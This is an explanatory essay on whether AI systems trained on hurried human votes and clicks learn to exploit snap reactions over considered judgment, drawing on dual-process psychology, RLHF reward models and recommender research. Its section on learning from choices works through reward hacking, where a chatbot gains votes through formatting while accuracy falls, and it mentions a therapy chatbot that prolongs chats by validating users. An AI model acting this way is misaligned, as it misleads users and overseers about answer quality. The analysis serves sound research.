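# Can AI models learn to exploit quick human reactions instead of considered judgment?

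## Quick reactions, considered judgment and how models learn from people

Many AI systems learn from records of how people behave. Social media companies train ranking algorithms on what users click and how long they linger, and chatbot developers train models on which of two answers people pick. Developers treat these records, which are plentiful and cheap to collect, as evidence of what people want. But people often respond before they have thought, and those responses may not reflect what they want.

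Visitors to LMArena, a public website, type a prompt, compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for one. One visitor chose an answer stating that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular pan over one explaining that the two hold different volumes. A minute of arithmetic shows that the rejected answer was right. The round pan covers about 64 square inches and the rectangular one 117, so at equal depth the rectangular pan holds nearly twice as much batter.

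Surge AI, which published the pair, thinks the wrong answer won because it looked more confident, though this is a guess about the voter's reasons. Surge AI also reviewed 500 LMArena votes and disagreed with 52 percent of them. It sells expert ratings and runs a competing leaderboard, so that figure needs some caution. Its claim that voters take two seconds is rhetoric rather than a measurement. Still, rankings can become unreliable when only 10 percent of votes come from careless or hostile visitors, as Zhao, Rush and Goyal showed in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*.

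The vote for the wrong pan was probably close to a pre-reflective reaction, a response that comes before deliberation, such as a glance or an impulsive click. A person's considered judgment is what they would conclude with time, information and attention. A model trained on many thousands of votes like this one may learn to write more answers like the first. Whether it does depends partly on human psychology and partly on how the training works.

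### Fast and slow thinking

Psychologists have long divided thinking into two kinds, popularly called System 1, which is fast and automatic, and System 2, which is slow and deliberate. A well-known puzzle illustrates the difference. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. What does the ball cost? Ten cents comes to mind at once, but the right answer is five cents, because if the ball cost ten cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20.

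Evans and Stanovich (2013), in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, prefer the terms Type 1 and Type 2, because "system" wrongly suggests two places in the brain. In their account, Type 1 processes supply a default response, and Type 2 reasoning sometimes overrides it. In one set of logic experiments they cite as evidence, 71 percent of participants accepted this argument as valid: no addictive things are inexpensive; some cigarettes are inexpensive; therefore, some addictive things are not cigarettes. The argument is invalid, but its conclusion is easy to believe. Only 10 percent accepted an argument of the same form that concluded some millionaires are not rich.

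Time pressure and simultaneous memory tasks both strengthen this belief bias and lower logical accuracy. Evans and Stanovich point out that guessing alone can't explain the effect of time pressure, because guessing would lower accuracy but also weaken the bias. Brain imaging studies also find different regions active when people answer by logic and when they answer by belief. People of higher cognitive ability resist the bias better, though mainly when instructed to reason logically.

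It is less clear how much deliberation improves accuracy. In *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, De Neys (2023) cites one of the largest studies of reasoning biases, in which limiting deliberation cut accuracy from 62 to 52 percent. In other experiments, participants answer the same problem twice, first against a deadline and then with unlimited time. Those who end up with the right answer often had it the first time.

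Melnikoff and Bargh (2018), in *The Mythical Number Two*, object to dividing mental processes into two types. The division assumes that four properties go together: whether a process is intentional, controllable, conscious and efficient (light on mental effort). They argue that nobody has shown that the four correlate. Psychologists have documented fast processes that people carry out on purpose, and spontaneous ones that take effort. On this view, a quick click need not be unconscious or out of the person's control.

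Evans and Stanovich had already conceded much of this. They treat speed, lack of awareness and bias as typical of Type 1 processes but not essential to them. They define a Type 1 process more narrowly, as one that runs by itself once triggered and makes little demand on working memory. Type 2 reasoning needs working memory and lets a person think through hypothetical situations. They also reject the idea that intuition always errs and deliberation always corrects. With three colleagues, they repeated the defense in *The Mythical Dual-Process Typology* (Pennycook, De Neys and colleagues, 2018), arguing that the theory needs one real dichotomy, not a set of features that occur together. Melnikoff and Bargh answered in *The Insidious Number Two* (2018) that a defining feature unrelated to anything else predicts nothing. They also quoted passages in which the defenders still describe Type 1 processing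 as fast. In *Hoist by its own petard* (2023), Melnikoff and Bargh called the theory's flaws fatal.

The critics seem to be right that the features do not always occur together. But the defenders have good evidence that time and effort change some answers, and this is what matters for training models. A model could exploit quick reactions whether or not the mind has two types of process, as long as people respond differently once they have had time to think. De Neys points out that no fixed number of seconds separates intuition from deliberation. "Quick" therefore has to mean quicker than another response measured for the same person or the same material.

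Evans and Stanovich also describe when fast responses go wrong. In what they call a benign environment, familiar cues are reliable and nobody arranges them to exploit people who respond automatically. An environment becomes hostile when others learn which simple cues trigger those responses and rearrange those cues for their own benefit. Their examples are advertisements and supermarket floor plans. Training on quick reactions could produce a similar environment without anyone intending it.

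### Attentional capture and processing fluency

Two well-studied effects suggest which cues a model might learn to exploit. Attentional capture occurs when an object draws a person's attention while they are looking for something else. It depends on salience, which is how much something stands out regardless of its value. Theeuwes (2023), in *The Attentional Capture Debate*, gives the example of a police car's flashing lights. When the object also draws the person's eyes, psychologists call the effect oculomotor capture. Sounds can also capture attention. *Revealing the stimulus-driven component of attention through modulations of auditory salience* gives the example of squealing tires that interrupt a conversation in the street.

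In the standard laboratory task, participants look for a diamond among circles while one item has an odd color. The color captures attention even though it is irrelevant to the task. Theeuwes argues that this happens when the diamond is easy to spot, because people then spread their attention over the whole display. When the diamond is hard to find, they search a few items at a time and can ignore the colored one. Researchers still disagree about the cause. *Top-Down Prioritization of Salient Items May Produce the So-Called Stimulus-Driven Capture* proposes that people have a standing goal of noticing whatever stands out, in which case capture would result from their goals. The experiments used simple shapes, but by analogy a bold heading should attract more attention from someone skimming a page than from someone checking it line by line.

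Processing fluency is how easy a mental task, such as reading or recognizing something, feels. *Fluency, prediction and motivation* (Yoo, Jasko and Winkielman, 2024) reviews experiments in which people judged simple statements as more true after seeing them repeatedly or in higher-contrast print. People also prefer names that are easy to pronounce. Participants liked androgynous faces when they only had to detect faces, but disliked the same faces when they had to sort them into male and female, which made the faces harder to process. But people who like puzzles may prefer some difficulty.

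People can also be less likely to reconsider an answer that comes to mind easily. *Response generation, not response execution, influences feelings of rightness in reasoning* describes earlier research that attributes the feeling of being right to this ease. According to Evans and Stanovich, people who feel confident in a first answer spend less time rethinking it, even on problems where confidence is unrelated to accuracy.

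People make similar errors with chatbot answers. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), longer explanations made participants more confident in a model's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) reports a randomized experiment on compar:IA, a chatbot arena run by the French Ministry of Culture. When a model had already answered the same opening prompt, the site could be randomly set to show the stored answer instantly instead of letting it unfold on screen. Showing it instantly lowered the answer's chance of winning a decisive vote by about 26 percentage points. Among the answers that did unfold on screen, a longer wait had no detectable effect on the vote, so visitors were not simply rewarding slowness. Whatever the psychological cause, a reward based on such votes would partly measure how the answer was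 displayed.

### From brain activity to a studied rating

Developers and researchers have used many kinds of human response as training signals or targets. The table lists them roughly in order, from involuntary reactions to considered judgments.

| Signal | What the record contains | How much choice and thought it reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Brain activity | Readings from a scanner or electrodes | No choice to give a particular response |
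| Gaze | Fixations (brief periods in which the eye rests on one point) | Some control, but salient objects can pull the eye |
| Dwell time | How long a person stays on or looks at an item | A mixture of interest, habit and distraction |
| Click | The opening of an item | Voluntary, often with little thought |
| One-tap reaction | A like, a heart or a thumbs-up | Voluntary; an opinion given in an instant |
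| Quick rating | A vote or score after a brief look | A deliberate act of judging, with little checking |
| Studied rating | A verdict after full reading and fact-checking | Voluntary and considered |

Brain activity and much eye movement are involuntary signals, which are measured responses that a person does not choose to give. Clicks and taps are voluntary, because the person could have held back, but they are not always considered. Someone can choose to open a post, regret it within a few seconds and open the next one anyway. Clicks, likes and time spent all count as engagement, the observable use of content. Engagement can differ from stated preference, which is what people say they want when asked.

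*The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difference with an imaginary "smart pantry" that restocks itself according to what its owner eats. The owner has been keeping a few small bags of Doritos as a compromise with temptation. The pantry orders large bags, then more of them, because the owner keeps finishing them. It predicts very accurately what the owner will eat, but the owner would be glad to be rid of it. A developer in this position has to infer the mental state behind the behavior, and more behavioral data is not enough to do that. An earlier paper, *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022), models the same problem mathematically, with a platform and a user who has conflicting impulses.

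The table is ordered by how deliberate each kind of judgment is, not by how accurate it is. *The Inversion Problem* acknowledges that automatic responses serve people well in familiar situations and sometimes beat deliberate ones. Experts who take their time also make mistakes, and the same article cites research suggesting that radiologists' errors may be as much as 25 percent more common at the end of a shift. *JudgmentBench* (2026) had annotators judge outputs whose quality the researchers had deliberately varied. Choosing between two outputs was faster than scoring with a detailed rubric (a median of 1.9 minutes compared with 4.7) and recovered the intended differences better, though it still took much longer than a glance. At the most deliberate end, Surge AI describes expert raters who spend up to several hours on one response, running the code and opening the citations.

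### How a model learns from choices

Developers rely on human choices to train a model when they cannot write down what a good output is. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses the example of comparing two poems. Nobody has a formula for which is better, but most people can pick one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback starts with a large set of such choices. The developer then fits a reward model, a second model that predicts human approval or behavior, and uses its scores to train the first model.

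The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model. Each answer gets a number r, its reward, and the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

P(A beats B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Equal rewards give a probability of one half. If people choose A 80 percent of the time, the odds are four to one, and the difference must be the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39. In training, the developer adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimizing the sum of −log P(chosen beats rejected) over all pairs. Singh, Nan and colleagues explain that LMArena uses the same formula to turn visitors' votes into a ranking. The formula does not take into account how long a person spent on a choice.

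A developer can then use the reward in two main ways. Best-of-n sampling leaves the chatbot unchanged: it drafts n answers, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score. Policy optimization changes the chatbot itself, so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting away from the original model. With a penalty of strength β on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another, the ideal result is

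new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(r/β)

A smaller β allows more drift. The penalty is there because a reward model is only a stand-in, and both methods favor answers it scores highly, including those it scores too highly. Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without achieving what it was meant to represent. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, discusses it alongside overoptimization, in which further gains in reward no longer improve outputs.

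An invented example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose a chatbot's answers differ only in whether they have headings and bold type and whether they are correct. The chatbot formats one answer in five. It gets 70 percent of its plain answers right but only 50 percent of its formatted ones, perhaps because padding brings in invented details. Careful readers give 10 points for a correct answer and 1 point for formatting. Hurried readers cannot tell which answers are correct. They choose a formatted answer over a plain one 80 percent of the time, and they pick at random when both answers are formatted or both are plain.

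The reward model learns from the hurried readers and gives every formatted answer a bonus of 1.39. Best-of-n sampling then returns a formatted answer whenever at least one draft is formatted, which happens with probability 1 − 0.8^n.

| Drafts per question (n) | Delivered answers with formatting | Quick votes won against a single unselected draft | Delivered answers that are correct | Careful readers' average score (out of 11) |
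|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 50% | 66% | 6.8 |
| 4 | 59% | 62% | 58% | 6.4 |
| 16 | 97% | 73% | 51% | 6.0 |

Policy optimization also puts a feature worth one point in eleven into nearly every answer when β is small. The odds of formatting start at one to four, and training multiplies them by 4^(1/β). The share of answers with formatting becomes 50 percent when β is 1, 80 percent when β is 0.5, and 98 percent when β is 0.25.

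The reward model in this example predicts the votes perfectly. More votes of the same kind would not help, because the error comes from the difference between hurried votes and those people would cast after a careful reading. Rankings can be adjusted for a feature that skews the votes once somebody has identified it, but unidentified features still affect the score. According to the software engineer Goedecke, the group behind LMArena began offering rankings in 2024 that adjust for answer length and formatting.

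### When a rising signal counts as exploitation

A claim that a model exploits quick reactions should be one that evidence could disprove. The claim holds only if a measure of quick reactions rises while a separate measure of considered judgment stays flat or falls. If both rise, the model has found something that people respond to immediately and also approve of later, such as a clear sentence or a good joke. If researchers measured only quick reactions, exploitation is possible but untested.

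The second measure has to be separate because a score can't be used to check itself. It might be a rating made after careful study, a survey of stated preferences, or a fact-check where the question is factual. None of these is perfect. For example, people can answer surveys carelessly, and a fact-check doesn't measure tone. The comparison also has to involve a change in the model, such as a version before and after training, or two versions that learned from different signals. The cake pan example doesn't meet this requirement because it shows a quick vote going against the arithmetic, but not a model that learned to win such votes.

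The imaginary chatbot meets the test for exploitation. As the number of drafts grows from 1 to 16, its share of quick votes rises from 50 to 73 percent while its careful score falls from 6.8 to 6.0. If formatted answers were instead correct as often as plain ones, 70 percent of the time, the careful score would rise from 7.2 to about 8.0, entirely because formatting earns one point. That would be a small improvement, but a researcher who measured only correctness would see no change and conclude that it was exploitation. Quick votes can't distinguish the two cases, because the chatbot wins 73 percent of them with 16 drafts in both.

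## A formal model of a platform that mistakes impulse for preference

A social media company can count how many posts a person views, but it can't see whether the person is glad to have viewed them. Kleinberg and colleagues built a mathematical model of a company that wants its users to be happy but can measure only how many posts they view. In the model, longer sessions can mean that users are getting more out of the platform or less, and the company can't tell which from session length alone.

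### How the model works

A user goes through a stream of items, such as posts or videos, one at a time. Two decision-makers share control. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the current item. System 2 looks ahead and considers what the rest of the session is likely to bring. Kleinberg and colleagues chose these names because they are evocative, and their mathematics comes mainly from economic research on self-control. The dispute over whether the mind has two types of process therefore matters little here. Four quantities determine what happens:

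- p is the probability that an item appeals to system 1. When it does, the user moves straight on to the next item without considering whether to leave. Kleinberg and colleagues call this property moreishness, as in potato chips.
- q is the probability, after each item, that system 2 still has something to gain from continuing. Once system 2 has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it.
- v is the average value of an item to system 2 while its interest lasts.
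- W is the value of whatever else the user could do in the time that one item takes.

A session begins with items that system 2 wants. If it has a 10 percent chance of being finished after each item, it wants ten items on average, and in general it wants 1/(1 − q). Each is worth v and costs W in lost time. The user may then be unable to stop. With probability p the last wanted item leads to one more, with probability p² to at least two more, and so on. These probabilities add up to p/(1 − p) unwanted items on average, each of which costs W and brings system 2 nothing. The expected session length T and the expected net utility S are therefore

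T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

System 2 also decides whether to open the app, based on a rough sense of how visits tend to go. If S would be negative, the user stays away, and both T and S are zero.

### Longer sessions that are worth less

Suppose v is 2, W is 1 and q is 0.9. System 2 then wants ten items and gains 1 from each, so the formulas reduce to T = 10 + p/(1 − p) and S = 10 − p/(1 − p). The company now starts choosing content that is more moreish.

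| p | Unwanted items | Session length (T) | Net utility (S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 13 | 7 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.909 (10/11) | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| 0.92 | – | 0 | 0 (a visit would be worth −1.5) |

As p rises from 0.5 to 0.9, sessions become 73 percent longer and lose almost nine-tenths of their value to the user, but the company sees only the added length. Just past p = 10/11 the user quits, which Kleinberg and colleagues compare to going "cold turkey". They prove that whenever moreishness is the only thing a company can change, the setting that produces the longest sessions always leaves the user with a net utility of zero.

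Session length would be a good guide to value for the user if system 1 played no part. With p at zero, raising q from 0.9 to 0.95 also lengthens sessions to 20 items, but those sessions are worth 20 to the user. A company whose average session grows to 20 items could have produced either result.

Kleinberg and colleagues deliberately assume a company that cares only about its users' welfare, so the problem does not depend on greed. Like the imaginary smart pantry, the company goes wrong because it treats what people do as proof of what they want, an assumption economists call revealed preference. A browser plug-in that reordered a feed on the user's behalf would make the same mistake if it learned only from the user's activity. Advertising revenue could make matters worse, but even without it the company would lack the information it needs about what its users want.

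### When more engagement does help

A company sets p, q and v only indirectly, by choosing features of the content such as topic or video length. Each choice produces some combination of the three. Kleinberg and colleagues call the set of available combinations the content manifold, and its shape determines whether pursuing engagement helps users. They compare some manifolds to salad, which is usually good for people to eat more of, and others to junk food.

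Many real cases probably lie in between, because content that appeals to impulse can also be more enjoyable on reflection. Suppose that v rises with moreishness, so that v = 2 + p, while W and q stay as before. Net utility then climbs from 10 at p = 0 to a peak of about 14.7 at p = 0.68, where sessions last about 12 items. Past that peak, utility falls while sessions continue to lengthen, and the longest sessions, of about 29.5 items, are again worth nothing to the user. Users would be better off if the company stopped near the peak, but it could not locate the peak from session lengths alone.

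Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the most engaging content is not the best content, at least one of two things must be true. Either it is more moreish, or it holds system 2's interest for longer while giving it less per item, like a long series of instructional videos when one short video would do. The second can happen without any impulsive behavior. With p at zero, ten items worth 2 each bring a net utility of 10, while twenty items worth 1.3 each bring only 6.

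If no content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value, the user loses little when the company maximizes engagement, measured by session length. For example, if p never exceeds 0.1 and every item is worth 2, the loss is at most about 0.22. If item values can vary by 0.1 in either direction and the best available content would produce ten-item sessions, the guaranteed limit on the loss rises to about 2.2. The company can't observe p or v, so it needs other evidence that these conditions hold.

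Kleinberg and colleagues suggest several places to look, including the number of people who visit at all. Suppose that the users in the worked example differ in how well they could otherwise spend their time, with W spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5. At p = 0.5, everyone visits and the average session is 11 items. At p = 0.9, the average session among visitors is 19 items, but 45 percent of the users have left. A company that tracked only the remaining users would count this change as a success.

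Breaks are another source of evidence. Suppose one item in ten is a pause that has no value or pull and leaves system 2's interest intact. When p is 0.9, these pauses shorten the average session from 19 items to about 15 and raise net utility from 1 to 4.6. When p is 0.5, they lower utility from 9 to 8.1, because they mostly interrupt people who wanted to continue. If many users leave as soon as a break appears, the content is probably moreish.

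The company could also survey people after a session, but comparing long sessions with short ones would not be enough. In the worked example at p = 0.5, longer sessions are worth more on average, because most of the variation in length comes from how long system 2 stays interested. The people who stayed longest would therefore report the most satisfaction, even though any change that made the content more moreish would leave users worse off. To detect that harm, the company also needs to compare satisfaction before and after a change in its content.

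### Whether system 2 is the true self

In the model, items are independent of one another, p stays constant through a session, and users don't form habits. Users also know, at least on average, what a visit will be worth to them. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge these simplifications and mention habit formation as a subject for later work. Their most important assumption is the moral one that system 2's preferences are the person's actual preferences and system 1 is an obstacle to them.

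The conclusions depend heavily on this choice. In the formula for S, an item that delights system 1 after system 2 has had enough counts as a pure waste of time. If each such item instead gives the user real pleasure worth x, net utility in the worked example becomes 10 − (1 − x) × p/(1 − p). With x at 0.5, a session at p = 0.9 is worth 5.5 instead of 1. If x is 1, moreishness does no harm, and if x is greater than 1, it benefits the user. Session lengths are identical in all these cases, as long as the user keeps visiting.

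Economists had argued over a similar assumption before the model appeared. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, criticize colleagues who treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to reconstruct what the person would have chosen without those mistakes. They argue that this approach assumes a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, and that psychology gives no reason to believe in such an agent. They also reject the reply that the agent is System 2. Slow reasoning evolved later than the automatic processes and seems mainly to assist them, so there is no basis for assuming that it has complete and consistent preferences of its own.

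Their main example is a cafeteria where a customer, Joe, picks whichever of cake and fruit is displayed more prominently. They imagine a SuperReasoner who has Joe's feelings but also perfect information, unlimited intelligence and complete self-control. He knows exactly how much the fruit would benefit his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. If those facts don't settle which is better overall, he breaks no rule of reasoning by taking the more prominent one. His choice then depends on the display, just as Joe's does, and there is no hidden preference to recover.

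Infante and colleagues also describe an experiment in which workers chose a free snack for delivery a week later. Those who chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier, were more likely to pick something unhealthy. This result fits the model poorly, because a choice made a week in advance should come from the forward-looking self. It is also a reason for caution about surveys, because people's answers may depend on when and how they are asked.

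But the criticism has limits. Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plainly mistakes, such as paying more than necessary for identical electricity. They also allow that a model with two selves may suit drug users who repeatedly try to quit and fail. Someone who deletes an app every month and reinstalls it is in a similar position, and so perhaps is someone who sets a time limit and keeps overriding it. A critic of the platform doesn't need to find an inner rational agent in these cases, because the person's regrets and attempts to stop are evidence of a conflict. The assumption of two selves is much weaker for someone who planned to watch ten videos, watches twenty and doesn't mind.

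Kleinberg and Mullainathan concede in a footnote to *The Inversion Problem* that nobody can hope to measure true preferences. They use "preferences" to mean what people would choose if they chose more deliberately and consciously. Researchers can at least approximate this more modest standard by giving people more time or asking them afterward.

### Inferring the state of mind behind a click

In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan, Ludwig and Raghavan propose a remedy called inversion, in which developers infer the mental state behind behavior instead of only predicting the behavior. They compare it to sonar. A submarine's crew records only how long sound takes to return, then converts those times into distances using the physics of sound in water, including the effects of temperature, pressure and salt. Interpreting clicks also requires a theory of how they arise, but people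 rarely notice this because a click seems to have an obvious meaning.

The same problem affects algorithms that learn from experts. Baseball umpires, for instance, call strikes in a zone that is shorter and wider than the rectangle in the rulebook. A robot umpire trained on their calls would reproduce that zone and score well on any test of agreement with umpires.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan suggest comparing behaviors that differ in how automatic they are, such as clicking on an article and commenting on it. If a type of content attracts many clicks but few slower responses, developers should be more suspicious of the clicks. A company could also survey a small sample of users about what they want, learn how their answers relate to their behavior, and apply the result to everyone else.

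Even comments are not fully considered, so giving them more weight than clicks would not be enough. To estimate what people would choose with still more thought, a developer has to extend the trend beyond the available data, and the estimate depends on whether the trend flattens or steepens. Predicting that requires a mathematical theory of automatic behavior. Kleinberg and Mullainathan say that psychology mostly lacks such theories and that, as far as they know, no formal technique yet combines them with machine learning.

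Search ranking offers one partial success. People tend to click on results near the top of the page even when better ones appear lower down. Researchers measured this habit with eye tracking, and search engineers used the findings to improve their rankings. The engineers corrected for this one distortion without working out everything in the searcher's mind.

### Evidence from return visits

A person who can't stop scrolling may still decide the next day whether to come back. In *System-2 Recommenders* (2024), Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues at Meta's research laboratory FAIR use this later decision to infer what a session was worth. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a user either visits or stays away, so a company may learn that its content has become too moreish only after that user has left. In Agarwal and colleagues' model, the frequency of a user's visits can rise and fall gradually.

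They use a Hawkes process, a statistical model in which each event makes further events more likely for a while. A user's rate of visits at a given moment is

rate = μ + the sum, over past visits, of a₁β₁e^(−β₁s) + a₂β₂e^(−β₂s)

Here μ is a basic rate of visits and s is the time since a given past visit. a₁ reflects how moreish that visit was for this user, and a₂ how useful it was. The key assumption is that β₁ is larger than β₂, so the pull of a moreish visit fades sooner. In the main simulations, β₁ is 4 and β₂ is 1. After one unit of time, the impulsive effect has shrunk to about 2 percent of its initial strength and the effect of usefulness to about 37 percent.

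Agarwal and colleagues prove that, given enough data, a platform can use the timing of visits alone to separate the two effects. The proof requires that the two effects fade at different rates, that the content varies enough from session to session, and that what the platform shows does not depend on when the user visited before. The last condition is hard to meet because recommendation systems usually adapt to each visit.

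Agarwal and colleagues tested the method only on simulated users. Recommendations based on the inferred usefulness reached the highest utility possible in the simulation. Recommendations based on usefulness and moreishness combined, as a stand-in for engagement, lost almost half of that utility once the two conflicted even slightly. This is encouraging but not surprising, since the simulated users behaved exactly as the method assumes. The method also needed a lot of data. One experiment used 1,024 samples of 1,000 sessions each, or about a million sessions for a single simulated user, although a company could pool data from people with similar behavior. When the effects of usefulness and moreishness faded at the same rate, the method could not separate them. An ingrained habit might produce exactly that pattern, and Agarwal and colleagues say they do not model long-term addiction.

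*Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) reports a live trial of a related idea on Pinterest, where users save images to look at again. The recommender took into account whether people would return to what they had saved. The number of active users rose by 0.1 percent, time in the app by 0.39 percent and sessions longer than five minutes by 0.41 percent. In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, a rise in both visitors and session length is a better sign than longer sessions alone, because moreishness by itself would drive some people away. But all these figures measure behavior, and people can return out of habit.

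Return visits are also rare, slow to arrive, and hard to attribute to any one recommendation. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) therefore looks for actions within a session that predict later activity. After the analysis accounted for how much each user had seen, saving items and engaging closely with varied content still predicted later activity, while several shallower signals changed from positive to negative. Given one user who became more active and one who did not, the predictions ranked the pair correctly 65 to 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. These are correlations, so training a recommender to produce more saves might not make people return.

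Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, combine what people choose with how they rate it afterward. They assume that both depend on an item's lasting value (enrichment) and immediate appeal (temptation), but that ratings depend more on enrichment. Suppose a documentary scores 8 for enrichment and 2 for temptation, while a reality show scores 3 and 9. A viewer who gives enrichment 40 percent of the weight when choosing will pick the show, by 6.6 to 4.4. If enrichment gets 80 percent of the weight when rating, the same viewer will rate the documentary higher, by 6.8 to 4.2. Comparing choices with ratings therefore helps separate enrichment from temptation.

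Recommending only the most enriching items would not solve the problem, because people may not choose them. One of the three researchers once ordered *Lawrence of Arabia* on DVD and returned it four months later, unwatched. Anwar and colleagues therefore try to maximize the enrichment people get from what they actually consume, taking into account what else they could be doing. Their method beat recommenders that ignored temptation, both in simulations and on MovieLens, a collection of real film ratings. The method relies on people rating items more thoughtfully than they choose them, which is plausible for film ratings but less so for a quick tap on a star.

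Users can also try to correct a platform themselves. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) extends the model to people who know that an algorithm is learning from them. System 2 decides whether to open an item, and system 1 decides how long to stay. If tempting videos hold someone for ten minutes and better ones for four, the platform profits more from recommending the better ones only if that person opens fewer than 40 percent of the tempting ones. Each time they refuse one, they give up some enjoyment now for better recommendations later. Only people who plan far enough ahead will find this worthwhile, and the others end up with whatever holds them longest.

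Shirali shows mathematically that a signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra click to register disinterest, can greatly reduce how far ahead users need to plan. The analysis also covers chatbots, including the example of a therapy chatbot that keeps conversations going by validating the user's feelings, even when this delays progress.

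## Facebook: algorithms trained on hurried and on deliberate choices

If hurried choices mislead an algorithm, one trained on slower choices should make fewer mistakes of the same kind. Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023), in *Automating Automaticity*, tested this prediction on people's tendency to favor their own group. Psychologists have found that snap decisions are often more prejudiced than slow ones. A recommender that learns from snap decisions may therefore pick up a prejudice that its users would not endorse. The researchers varied the time pressure in laboratory experiments, then examined two Facebook algorithms, one trained on hurried choices and the other on more deliberate ones.

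These algorithms all rank existing items, such as films and friends' posts, so the study can show whether an algorithm inherits a bias from quick choices, but not whether a model learns to generate new content that triggers quick reactions.

### From a biased click to a biased ranking

The researchers start with an equation for a single choice. Each item has a utility u, which is how much the user would value it on reflection. It also has a label g, which is 1 if the item comes from someone in another group (the out-group) and 0 if it comes from the user's own group. The probability that the user engages with the item is

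P(engage) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u × (1 − b_f × g)))

The bias b_f depends on the setting, where f is 1 when people choose fast and 0 when they choose slowly. The main assumption is that b₁ > b₀ ≥ 0, so bias is larger in fast settings, but some may remain in slow ones.

Suppose a post has a utility of 2, and the bias is 0.1 in slow settings and 0.4 in fast ones. The user engages with the post 88 percent of the time if it comes from their own group. If the same post comes from the out-group, the figure is 86 percent in a slow setting and 77 percent in a fast one. An algorithm that sees only the fast clicks will underestimate how much the user values the out-group post. (The equation works as intended only for items with positive utility. When u is negative, the bias term makes people more likely to engage with out-group items.)

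A ranking algorithm can spread this bias to posts that nobody has clicked on yet, because it predicts engagement with them by averaging over earlier posts with the same recorded features, such as topic, length and the author's group. If users avoid only some out-group posts, predicted engagement falls for all of them. The algorithm also pools data from many users, so unbiased users can receive rankings shaped by other people's bias.

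Averaging can also magnify a small bias. Click rates vary for many reasons the algorithm doesn't record, and this variation normally hides small differences between groups. In a simulation by Agan and colleagues, the average click rate is 1 percentage point higher for own-group posts than for out-group posts. Recorded features add variation with a standard deviation of 1 point, and unrecorded features add variation with a standard deviation of 5 points. A random own-group post then has a higher actual click rate than a random out-group post about 55 percent of the time. But the algorithm's predictions leave out the unrecorded variation, so the own-group post has the higher predicted click rate about 76 percent of the time. Rankings depend only on which prediction is higher, so a small gap in clicks can become a large gap in position.

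### Choosing films under time pressure

In the laboratory experiments, participants chose four films from a list of 42. Each film came with a real review, which the researchers attributed to a fictional recommender whose name suggested a race and gender. They assigned the names at random, so the names were unrelated to the quality of the films. A recommender counted as own-group if they shared the participant's race or gender.

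About half the participants had five minutes, a warning that this was not much time, and a clock that counted down in milliseconds. The rest had fifteen minutes and a slower clock. Everyone received a link to watch one of the films they had chosen, which gave them some reason to choose well.

The researchers then trained one algorithm on the rushed choices and another on the unrushed ones. Both were random forests, a standard method that combines many decision trees. They predicted choices from ten inputs, including the race and gender of both the participant and the person recommending the film. Each was trained on data from 70 percent of the participants in its condition, and both ranked films for the same remaining participants.

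| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 981, roughly matching the US population by race | 753 white men |
| Own-group preference, unrushed choices | 1.4 percentage points | 0.8 points |
| Own-group preference, rushed choices | 3.1 points | 0.5 points |
| Own-group advantage, recommender trained on unrushed choices | about 1 slot | 1.9 slots |
| Own-group advantage, recommender trained on rushed choices | 2.7 slots | 3.3 slots |

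As predicted, rushed participants in Experiment 1 preferred own-group recommendations about twice as strongly as unrushed participants did, and the recommender trained on rushed choices was more than twice as biased as the one trained on unrushed choices. A regression in the same paper gives slightly different preferences, 0.9 points without rushing and 3.0 points with it, and the difference between the rushed and unrushed preferences is statistically significant.

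In Experiment 2, the men showed no statistically significant own-group preference in either condition, and their estimated preference was smaller when they were rushed. Yet the recommender trained on rushed choices was again the more biased of the two. Agan and colleagues see this as evidence that an algorithm can reveal a bias too small to detect in the choices themselves. That is possible, but a recommender can also turn a chance pattern in its training data into a consistent gap in its rankings. The reported margins of error do not seem to account for this, and each condition produced only one recommender. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that time pressure caused the extra bias.

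The time pressure was also mild. In Experiment 1, rushed participants took 3.8 minutes on average, or about 9 seconds for each film they saw, while the others took 5.7 minutes, or about 13 seconds per film. One rushed participant complained that the timer left no time to read the recommendations, but most people had at least a few seconds to think.

People may also have looked at the names for a sensible reason, because film tastes differ somewhat by race and gender. The researchers reply that a useful hint should have influenced unrushed participants too. But someone with more time can read the review instead of guessing from the name, so relying on names under time pressure is not necessarily prejudice.

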